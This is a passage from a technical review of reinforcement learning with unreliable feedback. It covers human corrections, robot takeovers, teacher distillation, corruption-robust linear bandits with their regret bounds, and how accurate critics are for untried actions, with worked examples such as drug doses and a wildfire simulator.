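The margin m(a) is 0 for the corrected action and 0.05 for every other action. The loss reaches zero only when the corrected action's value is at least 0.05 above all the others.

This can fix case 2, in which false reports left A with a value of 0.1 and B with 0.7. Suppose a person sees the learner choose B and corrects it to A. B's term is the largest in the maximum, at 0.75, so the loss is 0.65. If training raises A and lowers B at the same rate, it stops when A reaches 0.425 and B reaches 0.375. A now ranks first, which averaging the other actions' values could never achieve, but B's value has fallen far below its true value of 0.7. Training on the false reports also keeps pulling A down and B up, so the correction may not last unless it has enough weight.

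ICoPro repeats three phases. It collects experience and corrections, trains on the corrections alone until the critic's highest-valued action matches 98% of them, and then trains on the proxy reward and the corrections together. In the last phase, it also creates pseudo-labels for states without a correction, using the highest-valued actions of the target network, an older copy of the critic that stays fixed for long stretches of training. The pseudo-labels don't replace any of the teacher's corrections.

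Jiang and colleagues tested ICoPro on Atari games, using an agent they had trained earlier as a simulated labeller. The table shows average scores with the larger of two label budgets, 2,000 to 16,000 corrections per game.

| Game | Labeller | Proxy reward only | Corrections only | ICoPro without pseudo-labels | ICoPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 790 | 1,214 | 1,275 |
| Boxing | 66.1 | 2.0 | 25.0 | 48.2 | 61.5 |
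| Battlezone | 24,485 | 17,058 | 16,573 | 18,112 | 20,030 |
| Frostbite | 5,648 | 2,766 | 3,207 | 3,874 | 4,818 |
| Alien | 2,909 | 1,320 | 2,067 | 1,835 | 2,360 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 13,259 | 17,805 | 23,344 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,540 | 1,774 | 3,052 | 2,580 | 3,188 |

ICoPro scored higher than training on either signal alone in all seven games, although another method that only copied the corrections matched it in Alien. Pseudo-labels helped in every game. However, the labeller had learned from the same proxy reward as ICoPro, usually with more than twice as much experience. The Atari results are therefore stronger evidence that corrections speed up learning than that they can fix a false reward.

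A driving simulator was a better test of that, because the researchers could vary the proxy reward. They used five versions, from a detailed one that rewarded speed and lane changes to one that only penalised crashes. Without corrections, a learner's behaviour depended heavily on the version, and it often learned to drive poorly. With 1,500 corrections, ICoPro came close to the labeller's driving under all five.

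The proxy reward also compensated for bad corrections. ICoPro performed well when up to about a quarter of the corrections were random, and with half of them random it did significantly better than the labeller. In Pong, an agent trained with a labeller that scored around −15 still scored above 10, though with a labeller that weak, more corrections could make the result worse. Jiang and colleagues expect the corrections and the proxy reward to complement each other because they probably fail in different situations, but leave the question of when this holds to future work.

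Corrections from people gave a similar result. With fewer than 500 of them and a reward that only penalised crashes, the simulated car crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% when it learned from the corrections alone. It also drove slightly faster.

### Correcting the critic after a human takeover

A critic can be wrong even when the reward is accurate, if it credits the wrong steps. Suppose a robot arm drifts off course, a person takes over and completes the task, and the robot receives a reward. Training then spreads some of that reward back to the moves that made the takeover necessary.

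Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, use the person's action to correct the critic. Their method, PACT, trusts the person from the start. It assumes that at the moment of takeover, the person's action is better than the one the robot would have taken. The correction then works as follows:

1. A small model, trained on 20 demonstrations, estimates how much of the task is complete. PACT looks for a drop in this estimate before the takeover and marks the stretch from the drop until progress resumes, or until the takeover if it doesn't.
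2. At the takeover, PACT subtracts the critic's value for the person's action from its value for the robot's action. If the result is negative, the critic already agrees with the person and PACT uses zero.
3. PACT subtracts this gap from the training targets for the marked stretch, with full weight at the end and only about 5% at the start.

For example, if the critic gives the robot's action 0.7 and the person's action 0.5, the gap is 0.2. A target of 0.65 falls to 0.45 at the end of the stretch, but only to 0.64 at its start. PACT also trains the policy directly, pulling it towards the person's action and pushing it away from the robot's.

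Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL, an established method that treats all steps alike, on five tasks with a real robot arm.

| | HIL-SERL | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| Success rate on assembly, the hardest task | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Share of steps under human control | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Average training time | 80.7 minutes | 63.0 minutes |

On an insertion task, the full method succeeded 90% of the time after 30 minutes, compared with 80% without training the policy directly and 60% without correcting the critic.

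The researchers also measured the critic's bias on the marked stretches, meaning its estimate minus the return that followed. With HIL-SERL, the bias was positive on all five tasks, from 0.019 to 0.114. With PACT, it was negative on all five, from −0.042 to −0.152, and further from zero on four of them. But the returns came from episodes that a person had rescued. A robot left alone after the same mistake would fail more often, so the true value of its action is probably lower than the return, and some of PACT's negative bias may not be an error.

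PACT's assumption about the person can be wrong too. If someone takes over needlessly, the policy still moves towards their action. The critic is partly protected because PACT lowers the critic's targets only where the progress model has also detected a drop. But that model can be wrong on tasks where progress naturally goes backwards or movements repeat.

### When imitating a better teacher lowers reward

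A teacher's advice can also be wrong for the learner even when it would be right for the teacher. This happens in on-policy distillation, in which a stronger language model, the teacher, helps train a smaller one, the student. The student writes an answer, and the teacher provides a correction for every token, which is a word or part of a word. The correction is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that token to the student's. Training makes the token more likely if the correction is positive and less likely if it is negative.

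*Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows when moving towards the teacher lowers the student's expected reward. If the student takes a small step towards the teacher at one decision and its later choices stay the same, its expected reward changes in proportion to the covariance between the teacher's correction and the student's own action value. Expected reward falls when the teacher tends to prefer tokens after which the student does worse.

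They illustrate this with two ways of solving a problem.

| | Student's choice | Teacher's choice | Student's success rate | Teacher's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 20% | 80% | 10% | 95% |
| Route 2 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 90% |

The student succeeds 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 66% of the time and the teacher 94%. If the student copies the teacher's choice of route but still has to finish alone, its success rate falls to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 24%. The teacher has a good reason to prefer route 1, but the student usually fails on it.

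A critic that knew the student's action values would detect the problem. Xu and colleagues don't train one. Their method, R²-OPD, trusts a verified outcome from the start, such as whether the final answer is correct. One outcome is a noisy measure of a token's value, but the average over many attempts is accurate. In a successful answer, the method gives more weight to corrections that make the student's tokens more likely. In a failed answer, it gives more weight to those that make them less likely. The weight is:

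1 / (1 + exp(−β z A / m))

Here A is the correction, z is 1 for success and −1 for failure, m is the median size of the corrections in the answer, and β controls how sharply the method distinguishes between them. Suppose a successful answer has two corrections, 1 and −1, and β/m is 1. Their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The method then rescales the weighted corrections to keep their total size at 2, which gives 1.46 and −0.54. Every correction keeps its sign, so the method never completely discards the teacher's corrections.

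The experiments used a β of only 0.001, which gives a median-sized correction a weight of about 0.50025, almost the same as no reweighting. Yet the share of the total correction that went against the outcome fell from about 53% to 28%. Most of the effect must therefore come from corrections on the order of a thousand times the median.

The table compares the method with standard distillation and OPDVR, which removes corrections that conflict with the outcome. Each score is an average percentage over seven mathematics tests or two programming tests.

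| Student and subject | Standard | OPDVR | R²-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, mathematics | 42.7 | 45.0 | 46.2 |
| 4 billion parameters, mathematics | 48.4 | 49.8 | 50.8 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, programming | 59.6 | 60.2 | 61.2 |

Only the first row is an average over training runs, with three for each method. In separate tests with one run each, reversing the preference for corrections that fit the outcome lowered the score by 3.8 points, and shuffling outcomes between answers lowered it by 1.7. So the match between outcomes and answers seems to matter, not just the rescaling.

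### Correct feedback that surprises the critic

A teacher is most useful when the critic is wrong, which is also when correct feedback looks like a mistake. REPaIR's bin task shows how correct feedback can look like a mistake. Starting from empty bins, the best episode has six placements at −1 each and a reward of 100, for a return of 94. Putting a fifth object in the first bin is a mistake, but the learner can take it out and still finish with 92. If the lowest best return is −10, criticism of that placement has a trust of 1 − 102/104, or about 0.02. With the thresholds for policy shaping, REPaIR would reverse this correct label. Recoverable mistakes like this may partly explain why REPaIR often did harm when every label was right.

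The danger is greater when the reward leaves out something the teacher cares about. In Seaquest, a game about a submarine, ICoPro's proxy reward never properly rewarded rescuing divers. After corrections from people, the agent rescued an average of 3.2 divers per episode, compared with 1.9 for the simulated labeller, which had trained on the reward for 46 times as many steps. An agent that learned from the corrections alone rescued 2.1. The values learned by a critic trained only on that reward would have given little support to corrections towards the divers, so using those values to reject corrections would probably have blocked the improvement.

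When the reward is accurate, wrongly rejecting advice may harm learning less than wrongly accepting it. In the grid world, Scherf and colleagues varied how often the signs of doubt were misleading. LUNAA still learned faster than a learner without advice when half of the correct advice appeared doubtful, but it learned more slowly when half of the incorrect advice appeared confident. A learner can still discover the right action after rejecting good advice, but it keeps repeating the mistake if it follows bad advice.

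The learner can also reduce the risk by keeping doubtful feedback instead of discarding it. In the four-action example, one approval of D had a 31% chance of being right. If the teacher's errors are independent, a second approval raises the probability that D is good to 64%, and a third raises it to 88%. A learner that tests each approval separately and discards any with less than a 50% chance of being right would reject all three. Keeping doubtful feedback is riskier when the teacher repeats the same mistake, as in LUNAA's hardest test.

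Results from language models slightly favour partial rejection. R²-OPD scored 1.0 to 1.2 points higher than OPDVR, which removes conflicting corrections entirely. When Xu and colleagues varied β on the smaller student, scores were about 46.1 to 46.7 for β between 0.0001 and 0.1, and about 45.5 to 46.5 for β of 1 or more, where the method is closer to full rejection. The score ranges overlap and each score comes from a single run, so the advantage of keeping some weight on surprising feedback could be small.

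## When actions are alike enough to share evidence

A weighted average of other actions' values can't exceed the highest of them, so it can't raise an underrated action's estimate above that value. To do that, the learner must assume that the same rule predicts every action's value from its features, such as the dose of a drug or the price of a product. It can then learn the rule from feedback it trusts and apply it to an action whose feedback it doesn't trust.

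If actions are unrelated, reports on three of them reveal nothing about a fourth. An average weighted by similarity assumes only that similar actions have similar values. A linear model makes a stronger assumption, that value is a weighted sum of features:

value = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

Here x₁ to x_d are the action's d features, which the learner can see, and θ₁ to θ_d are weights it has to learn. Because all actions share these weights, a report on one action is evidence about the others. A bandit with values of this form is called a linear bandit.

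### Four doses of a drug

Suppose a learner chooses between doses 1 to 4 of a drug, with true values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Reports on the first three doses are accurate, but every report on dose 4 is 0.1. The learner ignores those reports and estimates the value of dose 4 from the other doses. Its linear model has two features, the dose and a constant 1, so it fits a straight line. The similarity-weighted average gives dose 3 twice the weight of dose 2 and four times the weight of dose 1.

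| Assumption | Estimate for dose 4 | Learner's choice | True value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses are unrelated, so only the report counts | 0.1 | Dose 3 | 0.2 |
| Similar doses have similar values | 0.49 | Dose 3 | 0.2 |
| Value follows a straight line | 0.8 | Dose 4 | 0 |

The learner can find the best dose with a line because a line can extend a trend beyond the values it was fitted to. But this works only if the learner leaves out the false report. The best-fitting line through all four reports is almost flat, falling by 0.01 per dose, so the learner would pick dose 1, the worst.

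That line also makes the wrong report look false. The false report, for dose 4, has pulled the line towards itself, so its residual (the gap between a report and the fitted line) is only 0.21, while the accurate report for dose 3 has a residual of 0.28. A better test is to leave out each report in turn and predict it from the other three. The report for dose 4 then differs from its prediction by 0.7, and the next largest difference is 0.47. Without dose 4, the remaining reports also lie exactly on a line. The learner needs at least four doses for this test, because with three, any two define a line and any of the three reports could be the false one.

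### A lie or a real exception

Now suppose the report of 0.1 is accurate because the drug is toxic at dose 4. The learner sees the same four numbers as before, and the line still predicts 0.8, so the learner makes the same correction and recommends dose 4 even though it is harmful.

| | Loss if the report is false | Loss if dose 4 is toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Believe the report and choose dose 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
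| Believe the line and choose dose 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

The miss of 0.7 doesn't show whether the report or the line is wrong. A larger miss wouldn't show this either, unless the learner knew that lies of that size were more common than exceptions of that size. With the losses in the table, following the line is better on average only if a lie is more than 2.5 times as likely as an exception. If 5% of reports are false and 5% of drugs are toxic at the highest dose, the learner should believe the report.

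More trials of dose 4 won't show whether it is toxic if a faulty sensor reports 0.1 every time, because repeated toxic reactions would produce the same results.

### Limiting the total corruption

Research on corrupted linear bandits makes the problem manageable by assuming a limit on total corruption. In *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who sees which action the learner takes and then changes the reported reward. The corruption budget C limits the sum of the absolute changes over all rounds. With a budget of 7, the attacker can lower the report on dose 4 from 0.8 to 0.1 ten times. If the learner keeps trying dose 4 after that, accurate reports eventually outweigh the false ones.

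The method keeps a list of actions that could still be the best. In each phase it takes a planned mix of actions from the list so that the reports cover every feature, then drops the actions that look clearly worse. The margin for dropping an action grows with C, so a few false reports can't eliminate the best one. The method requires a fixed list of actions that the learner can take repeatedly, so it wouldn't suit a website that has a different set of articles to recommend to each visitor.

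He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, allow the available actions to change every round. They build on a standard method called OFUL, which fits the weights to past reports and draws a confidence region around them, containing all the weights that remain plausible. It then takes the action with the highest value under any weights in the region:

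score = estimated value + β × uncertainty

β is the size of the region. The uncertainty of an action with features x is √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), where the matrix Σ adds up the products xxᵀ for all past actions, plus a small constant term. If every action had a feature of its own, this would be about 1/√n after n attempts. With shared features, attempts at similar actions reduce it too. After ten reports on each of doses 1, 2 and 3, and without the constant term, the uncertainty is 0.18 for dose 2, 0.29 for doses 1 and 3, and 0.48 for dose 4, which the learner has never tried.

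According to *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021), an attacker can make OFUL, a linear bandit algorithm, choose almost any action in nearly every round, using total corruption that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

### Why reports on unfamiliar actions count for less

A false report does the most damage when the action has high uncertainty, because few other reports constrain the weights that determine its value. He and colleagues therefore give each report a weight:

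weight = min(1, α / uncertainty)

If α is 0.2, a report on dose 2 has a weight of 1, a report on dose 1 or 3 has 0.69, and a report on dose 4 has 0.41. A corruption of size c adds an error of at most c × weight × uncertainty to the fit, measured on the scale of the confidence region. The weight limits this error to αc, however unfamiliar the action, so corruption totaling C adds at most αC. He and colleagues enlarge the region by this amount and choose α so that αC is about the same size as the error from ordinary noise.

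Suppose the learner has ten accurate reports on each of the first three doses, all with full weight, and then receives only 0.1s on dose 4. If every report counts equally, nine 0.1s tilt the line downwards and make dose 1 look best. With the weights, it takes sixteen. This protects the learner from a short run of false reports. But the weights depend only on the action's features, so they discount true reports too. If dose 4 really is toxic, the learner needs seven more bad outcomes than it would with equal weights before its estimates stop favouring that dose.

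Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, also limit the influence of surprising reports. They use the Huber loss, which grows with the square of the prediction error up to a threshold and linearly beyond it. This helps when ordinary noise sometimes produces extreme values, but it also limits the influence of an accurate report on a toxic dose.

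### What the guarantees say

Researchers compare these methods by their worst-case regret over T rounds. He et al. prove a bound of d√T + dC, leaving out constants and logarithms, where d is the number of features and C is the corruption budget. Without corruption, only the first term remains. An earlier method had a bound of d√T + dC√T, in which the corruption term also grows with the number of rounds. With ten features, a million rounds and a budget of 100, the corruption term was 1,000,000 under the earlier bound, which allows a loss of one point of reward in every round, and is 1,000 under the newer one.

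The number of features matters more than the number of actions. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound with a corruption term of KC for K unrelated actions. With 1,000 actions described by the same ten features, the term is 1,000C if the learner treats the actions as unrelated and 10C if it uses a correct linear model. Bogunovic and colleagues show that no method can do better than dC in the worst case, where d is the number of features. In their example, each action has its own feature, so d = K and reports on one action can't be used to learn about another.

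The bound also depends on what the attacker knows. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) studies a weaker attacker who must commit to the corruption before seeing the learner's action. The paper measures corruption by C∞, the sum over all rounds of the largest corruption planned for any action. A learner that picks its actions at random can reduce the corruption term to √d × C∞, because the attacker can't wait for a round in which the learner tries an unfamiliar action. No deterministic method can achieve this, since the attacker can predict its choices.

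Choosing actions at random can also help an attacker. If true values change over time, learners often divide each report by the probability of having taken that action, which makes their estimates right on average. A report on an action with a 1% probability is then multiplied by 100, along with any corruption in it. Di and Gu (2026) explain in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* that an attacker who sees the action can save the whole corruption budget for such rounds. Their method replaces the division with an estimate that has a separate limit on corruption for each action.

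The table leaves out constants and logarithms of T. K is the number of available actions.

| Result | Setting | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Bogunovic and colleagues | Fixed list of actions | √(dT log K) + d^1.5 × C |
| He and colleagues | Available actions can change | d√T + dC |
| Liu and colleagues | Attacker can't see the current action | d√T + √d × C∞ |
| Tani and Futami | Extreme noise with finite variance | d√T + d × max(1, C) |
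| Di and Gu | True values change over time | √(dT log K) + dC |

Tani and Futami's method also works when the noise has infinite variance, but the bound gets worse. For example, if the noise has finite moments only up to order 1.5, the corruption term grows by a factor of T^(1/6) over T rounds, which is a factor of 10 over a million rounds.

These bounds assume that the learner knows the budget. If it doesn't, He and colleagues recommend acting as if the budget were √T, or 1,000 for a million rounds. The method then keeps its d√T bound if the actual corruption is at most √T, but with more corruption the learner can lose reward in every round. They prove that if the attacker sees the current action, this is nearly unavoidable for any method that does well without corruption. Such a method rarely takes actions that look bad, so an attacker who makes the best action look bad has to falsify only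 a few reports. The learner can do better if the attacker can't see the current action. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) gives a bound of d√T + d^1.5 × C for this case, even if the budget is unknown.

The advantage was modest in the simulations from *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026), where actions also used up limited resources. An attacker made the best action look worse in up to 1,000 of 20,000 rounds. Relative regret rose from 0.76% without corruption to 1.33% for the robust method and 2.01% for the standard one.

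None of these bounds helps against the sensor that always reports 0.1 for dose 4. Every use of dose 4 adds 0.7 to the total corruption, so if the learner keeps choosing it, C grows in proportion to T and the bounds no longer rule out a loss in every round. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) criticise the fixed budget for a similar reason in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*. They argue that real evaluators are often honest on some topics and consistently biased on others, so a learner needs to judge whether to trust an evaluator in each context, with the help of occasional audits.

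### When the features are wrong

So far, the linear model has been correct and the feedback false, but the reverse is true if dose 4 is toxic. Dose 3 is then the best choice. A straight line is highest at one end unless it is flat, so a learner that relies on one ranks either dose 1 or dose 4 first. It loses at least 0.4 every time it picks either of them. More accurate reports won't help, because no straight line can represent the true values.

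More features would help, but they weaken the check on false reports. If the learner adds the square of the dose, the best fit to the four reports is a curve that puts dose 2 just ahead of dose 3, for a loss of only 0.2. With four suitable features, the model can match any four reports exactly, so no report looks out of place, even a false one.

Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, prove that one exceptional action can be enough to make a linear bandit method fail. Over T rounds, a method with near-optimal regret on truly linear problems can take inferior actions only about √T times in total. If there are about √T such actions, the method tries at least one of them only a few times. Suppose that action is in fact the best, although its features predict a lower reward. The method will probably never try it often enough to find out, so it loses reward in almost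 every round.

One proposed method tests first whether a linear model of the features predicts the actions' values. With d features, the learner tries d + 1 actions several times each, fits the weights to the first d, and predicts the value of the last one. If the prediction differs from the reported values by more than chance would explain, the learner switches to a method that ignores features and learns about each action separately. On Yahoo search data with 500 actions and 50 features, the test correctly rejected the linear model after 70 attempts at each of 51 actions, or 3,570 rounds. With ten attempts each, the test failed to reject the linear model, so the learner kept using it.

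This test works best when the model is wrong about most actions. If only one of 500 actions is an exception, a random sample of 51 misses it about 90% of the time. The test also has the same ambiguity as the dose example, since consistently false reports on one sampled action could make the learner abandon good features.

Wrong features can be treated mathematically as corruption: if the linear model is off by at most ε for every action, that is equivalent to a corruption budget of εT over T rounds. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) gives a regret bound in which this error adds about εT√d, where d is the number of features. With ten features and an ε of 0.01, it could add about 32,000 to the regret over a million rounds, three times the d√T term. A small error in the features can therefore matter more than a few large corruptions, because it affects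 every round.

But the learner should rely on the features when the feedback is false, and on the feedback when the features are wrong. Bogunovic and colleagues point out that designers can choose to count corruption as part of the reward, depending for example on whether they consider a fake click on an advertisement beneficial. The choice changes regret by at most about C, so it matters little if C is small, but in the dose example it determines which dose is best.

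Some errors in the features are harmless. Liu and colleagues show that methods designed for corrupted feedback can handle a model that is very wrong about bad actions, as long as its errors shrink for actions close to the best. For example, if a model overrates an action by less than the gap between that action and the best one, the action still looks worse than the best. The toxic dose fails this condition because the line overrates it by 0.7, and it is only 0.5 worse than dose 3. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) also identifies conditions under which simple methods can learn good behaviour from a badly wrong linear model.

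### How a neural critic shares evidence

A neural critic can link the values of different actions without a list of features. In deep Q-learning, a single set of network weights produces the values of all actions, as *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) describes. Training on one action changes those weights, which usually changes the values of other actions too.

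The neural tangent kernel measures this effect. For two pairs of states and actions, it multiplies each weight's effect on the first value by its effect on the second and adds up the products. *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that when the kernel is large, an update to one value can substantially change the other. For a small update:

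change in the other value ≈ learning rate × error × kernel

The dose example shows how a false report spreads this way. For a straight line, a weight's effect on the value equals its feature, so the kernel is 1 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 13 for doses 3 and 4, and 1 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 17 for dose 4 with itself. Suppose the critic starts with the correct values, has a learning rate of 0.01, and trains only on false reports of 0.1 for dose 4.

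| Dose | Before | After one false report | After many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

The false reports distort all four estimates, although the learner received no new feedback on the first three doses. Dose 4 still ranks first, which happens to be right if the reports are false but would be harmful if the dose were actually toxic. A learner that stored each dose's value separately would have lowered only its estimate for dose 4 and switched to dose 3.

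The designer chose the features in this example, but a neural network learns its own, so its measure of which actions are alike can change during training. If the network treats two actions as similar because they look alike on the screen, a false report on one can distort the estimated value of the other, even if their true values are unrelated. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) acknowledges that the usual kernel analysis relies on assumptions that don't match normal reinforcement learning, so the kernel is only a rough guide to this process.

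Sharing evidence can cause problems even when every reward is accurate. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) identifies how a network generalises between values as one root cause of divergence, in which training becomes unstable instead of settling on good estimates. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) finds that a value typically changes even when its state and action aren't in the current training batch.

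Some methods deliberately share evidence between actions by splitting each action's value into a part common to the whole state and a part specific to the action. Plain Q-learning with separately stored values updates only the action taken, but the shared update in *V-SHARE* (2026) spreads the error to every action in that state. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) shows that changing the common part moves all the values by the same amount, including those of actions that received no direct feedback. A false report that affects only this part therefore doesn't change which action ranks first in the state, but it does distort the values of earlier actions that lead to the state, as in the corridor example.

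## How accurate the estimates for untried actions are

Correcting feedback with the values of other actions works only if those values are accurate, and a critic's values are usually least accurate for actions the learner didn't take. A learner that picks action A sees only what A earned at that moment, so its estimates for B, C and D depend on other occasions when it tried them, on network weights they share with A, and on estimates of the states they would have led to.

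Moghaddasi (2026) proves in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* that a critic that can store each value separately can fit every observed outcome and still be wrong about untried actions. Suppose a learner picks action D 10% of the time. After ten visits to a state, there is a 35% chance that it has never tried D there. If it hasn't, raising the estimate for D by 1 wouldn't change the critic's fit to the data, because the data contain no outcome for D. But it would raise the average value of the learner's choices by 0.1, so the advantage of another action, A, would fall by 0.1. A neural critic's estimates can't vary as freely because they share weights.

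### How much error a ranking can tolerate

Suppose every estimate is within e of the true value. If Q₁ is the true value of the better of two actions and Q₂ that of the worse, the better action's estimate is at least Q₁ − e and the worse action's is at most Q₂ + e. The better action is therefore sure to rank first only if:

Q₁ − Q₂ > 2e

In the four-action bandit, A and B differ by 0.1, so e must be below 0.05 to guarantee the right order. A and C differ by 0.5, so e only has to be below 0.25. If e is 0.1, the critic might estimate A at 0.7 and B at 0.8, but its estimate for C can't be above 0.4.

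By the same reasoning, a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate loses at most 2e, so it can still avoid bad actions when its critic is too inaccurate to identify the best one. In Case 1, where D's report is false, a learner that replaces that report with the average of its estimates for A, B and C avoids D however wrong those estimates are. It also avoids C if e is below 0.25.

Errors in a critic's estimates often do less harm than they would in the worst case. A critic that overestimates all four actions by 0.3 still ranks them correctly. If its errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, it ranks B above A about 24% of the time, but C above A only about 0.02% of the time.

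*From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the condition for critics that predict whether a task will succeed. If two actions' success probabilities differ by more than twice the error the critic can introduce, their expected scores are in the right order. If the difference is smaller, the critic's bias can reverse the order, and more attempts won't necessarily correct it.

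### Replaying a wildfire with different actions

Researchers usually test a critic by comparing its predictions with what happened after the actions the agent took, as in the bias measurements for PACT. To test its estimates for the other actions, they have to return to the same state and try them.

Moghaddasi built a simulator for this called FLARE, in which four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. At each step, each of the eight agents picks one of 20 actions, which combine a move with a way of suppressing the fire. FLARE can save its state at any moment, including that of its random number generator, and replay from there with a different action but the same random events. Keeping the random events the same makes the comparison far more precise. In one test, using different events for the two replays increased the variance of the measured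 credit 934-fold.

The critics learned from accurate rewards and predicted the team's return for each action an agent could take. An action's credit was its advantage over the agent's usual choices. Moghaddasi compared this credit with the results of replaying all 20 actions to the end of the fire.

The four critics passed the usual test, explaining 91% to 95% of the variation in returns for the actions taken. But the credit they assigned was about 9 to 16 times the credit measured by replaying each action 16 times, and 20 to 42 times the measured credit at earlier moments with 64 replays. Noise in the replays inflates the measured credit, so these ratios probably understate the problem.

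One critic could predict returns well and still give the wrong credit. Its typical error in predicting returns was 0.0117, small compared with the variation between fires. Most of that error was the same for all of an agent's actions, so it cancelled when the critic compared them, leaving a typical error of about 0.0013. But the measured credit was typically only about 0.00014, roughly a ninth of the remaining error.

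The critics also ranked the 20 actions in almost the same order for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, and untrained critics did much the same. For each critic, Moghaddasi examined 64 cases, each with one agent at one moment. In 19 to 47 of these cases, depending on the critic, none of the 20 actions changed the outcome in any replay, but the critic assigned them credit anyway.

If the credit were too large by a constant factor, it would do little harm, because the training algorithm rescales it. The order of the actions matters more, but the benchmark couldn't show whether the critics ranked them correctly. The critics' rankings had almost no correlation with the rankings from the replays, but rankings from separate halves of the replays barely matched each other either. Even 256 replays per action, which Moghaddasi ran for one critic, were too few to rank the actions reliably.

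He also trained policies with different kinds of feedback. The burn score is each cell's burning time, capped and averaged over the map, so lower is better.

| Feedback during training | Burn score |
|---|---|
| The same team reward for every agent | 26.6% |
| Credit from a learned critic | 27.0% |
| Reward for suppression on or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Credit from replay | 20.9% |

Replay credit outperformed each of the others in all eight paired training runs. It was simpler than the credit used to grade the critics, because it measured only how much burning an agent's suppression prevented in the next step.

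The result for learned credit is harder to interpret, because four of its eight policies had stopped changing by the end of training. A limit on action scores made this possible. Without the limit, learned credit had a burn score of 27.3%, compared with 26.6% for the team reward. Also training the critic on one-step replays of untaken actions improved the score only to 26.9%. These results come from one simulator and one type of critic, but they show that a good fit to returns isn't enough to justify using a critic to overrule feedback.

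### Ranking actions far from the outcome

Liu and colleagues ran a similar check on language models that complete household tasks in a text-based world or shop on a simulated website. They sampled several actions from the same point in a task and continued from each one several times. They then compared the average outcomes with how a critic trained with PPO ranked the actions. The critic ordered pairs of actions less accurately the further they were from the end of the task, and its accuracy was close to chance for the earliest decisions. Its accuracy improved during training, but not steadily.

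The critic may not be the only reason. An early mistake often leaves time to recover, so the true differences in value between early actions are probably smaller, and ranking them would require a more accurate critic.

Their method, SCALE, trains the critic to predict the probability of eventual success as well as the return. An action receives extra credit if this probability rises after it and loses credit if it falls. SCALE multiplies the extra credit by a measure of how reliable the predictions are:

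weight = (1 − B / V₀) × (1 − V / V₀)

B is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. V is the variance of the prediction errors, and V₀ is the variance of the outcomes. A negative factor counts as zero.

For example, if half of the attempts succeed, V₀ is 0.25. If the predictions have a Brier score of 0.15 and are right on average, V is also 0.15, and the weight is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A critic that always predicts 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, so its weight is zero.

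The table shows average success percentages for Qwen3-8B, a language model, on two tests of tool use.

| Method | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 51.75 | 49.12 |
| Without the reliability weight | 48.00 | 45.83 |
| Without success credit | 46.25 | 43.97 |
| Ordinary PPO | 36.25 | 26.68 |

Success credit without the weight raised the scores by less than two points, and adding the weight raised them by more than three more. But removing the weight also makes the extra credit larger, so a small fixed weight might have produced some of the same gain. Much of the advantage over PPO remained without success credit, so using the predictions as credit can't explain all of that advantage.

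The weight is a single number for each round of training, so it is the same for early and late decisions, even though the critic was much less reliable for early ones. It also reflects only the situations the learner encountered. Liu and colleagues show that a low Brier score limits the error for an untried action only if the data cover the situations that would follow it. Their bound on the average error is √(C × B), where B is the Brier score and C is the largest factor by which any situation is more common after that action than in the data as a whole. If the situations that follow an action make up 1% of the data, C is at least 100. Even a Brier score of 0.01 then gives a bound of at least 1, which is useless because an error in a probability can't exceed 1.

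SCALE also assumes that the success labels are correct. If a judge consistently passes one kind of failed attempt, a critic that learns to predict those passes will look reliable.

### When trying an action corrects its value

If a critic overrates an untried action, the learner is likely to try it. In a bandit with accurate rewards, trying it corrects the error. Suppose the learner values D at 0.9 when its true value is 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.5, one try lowers the estimate to 0.55, and A ranks first again. Kumar, Gupta and Levine call this corrective feedback in *DisCor* (2020). Corrective feedback doesn't help with underrated actions, which the learner tends to avoid, or with false reports like those on D in case 1.

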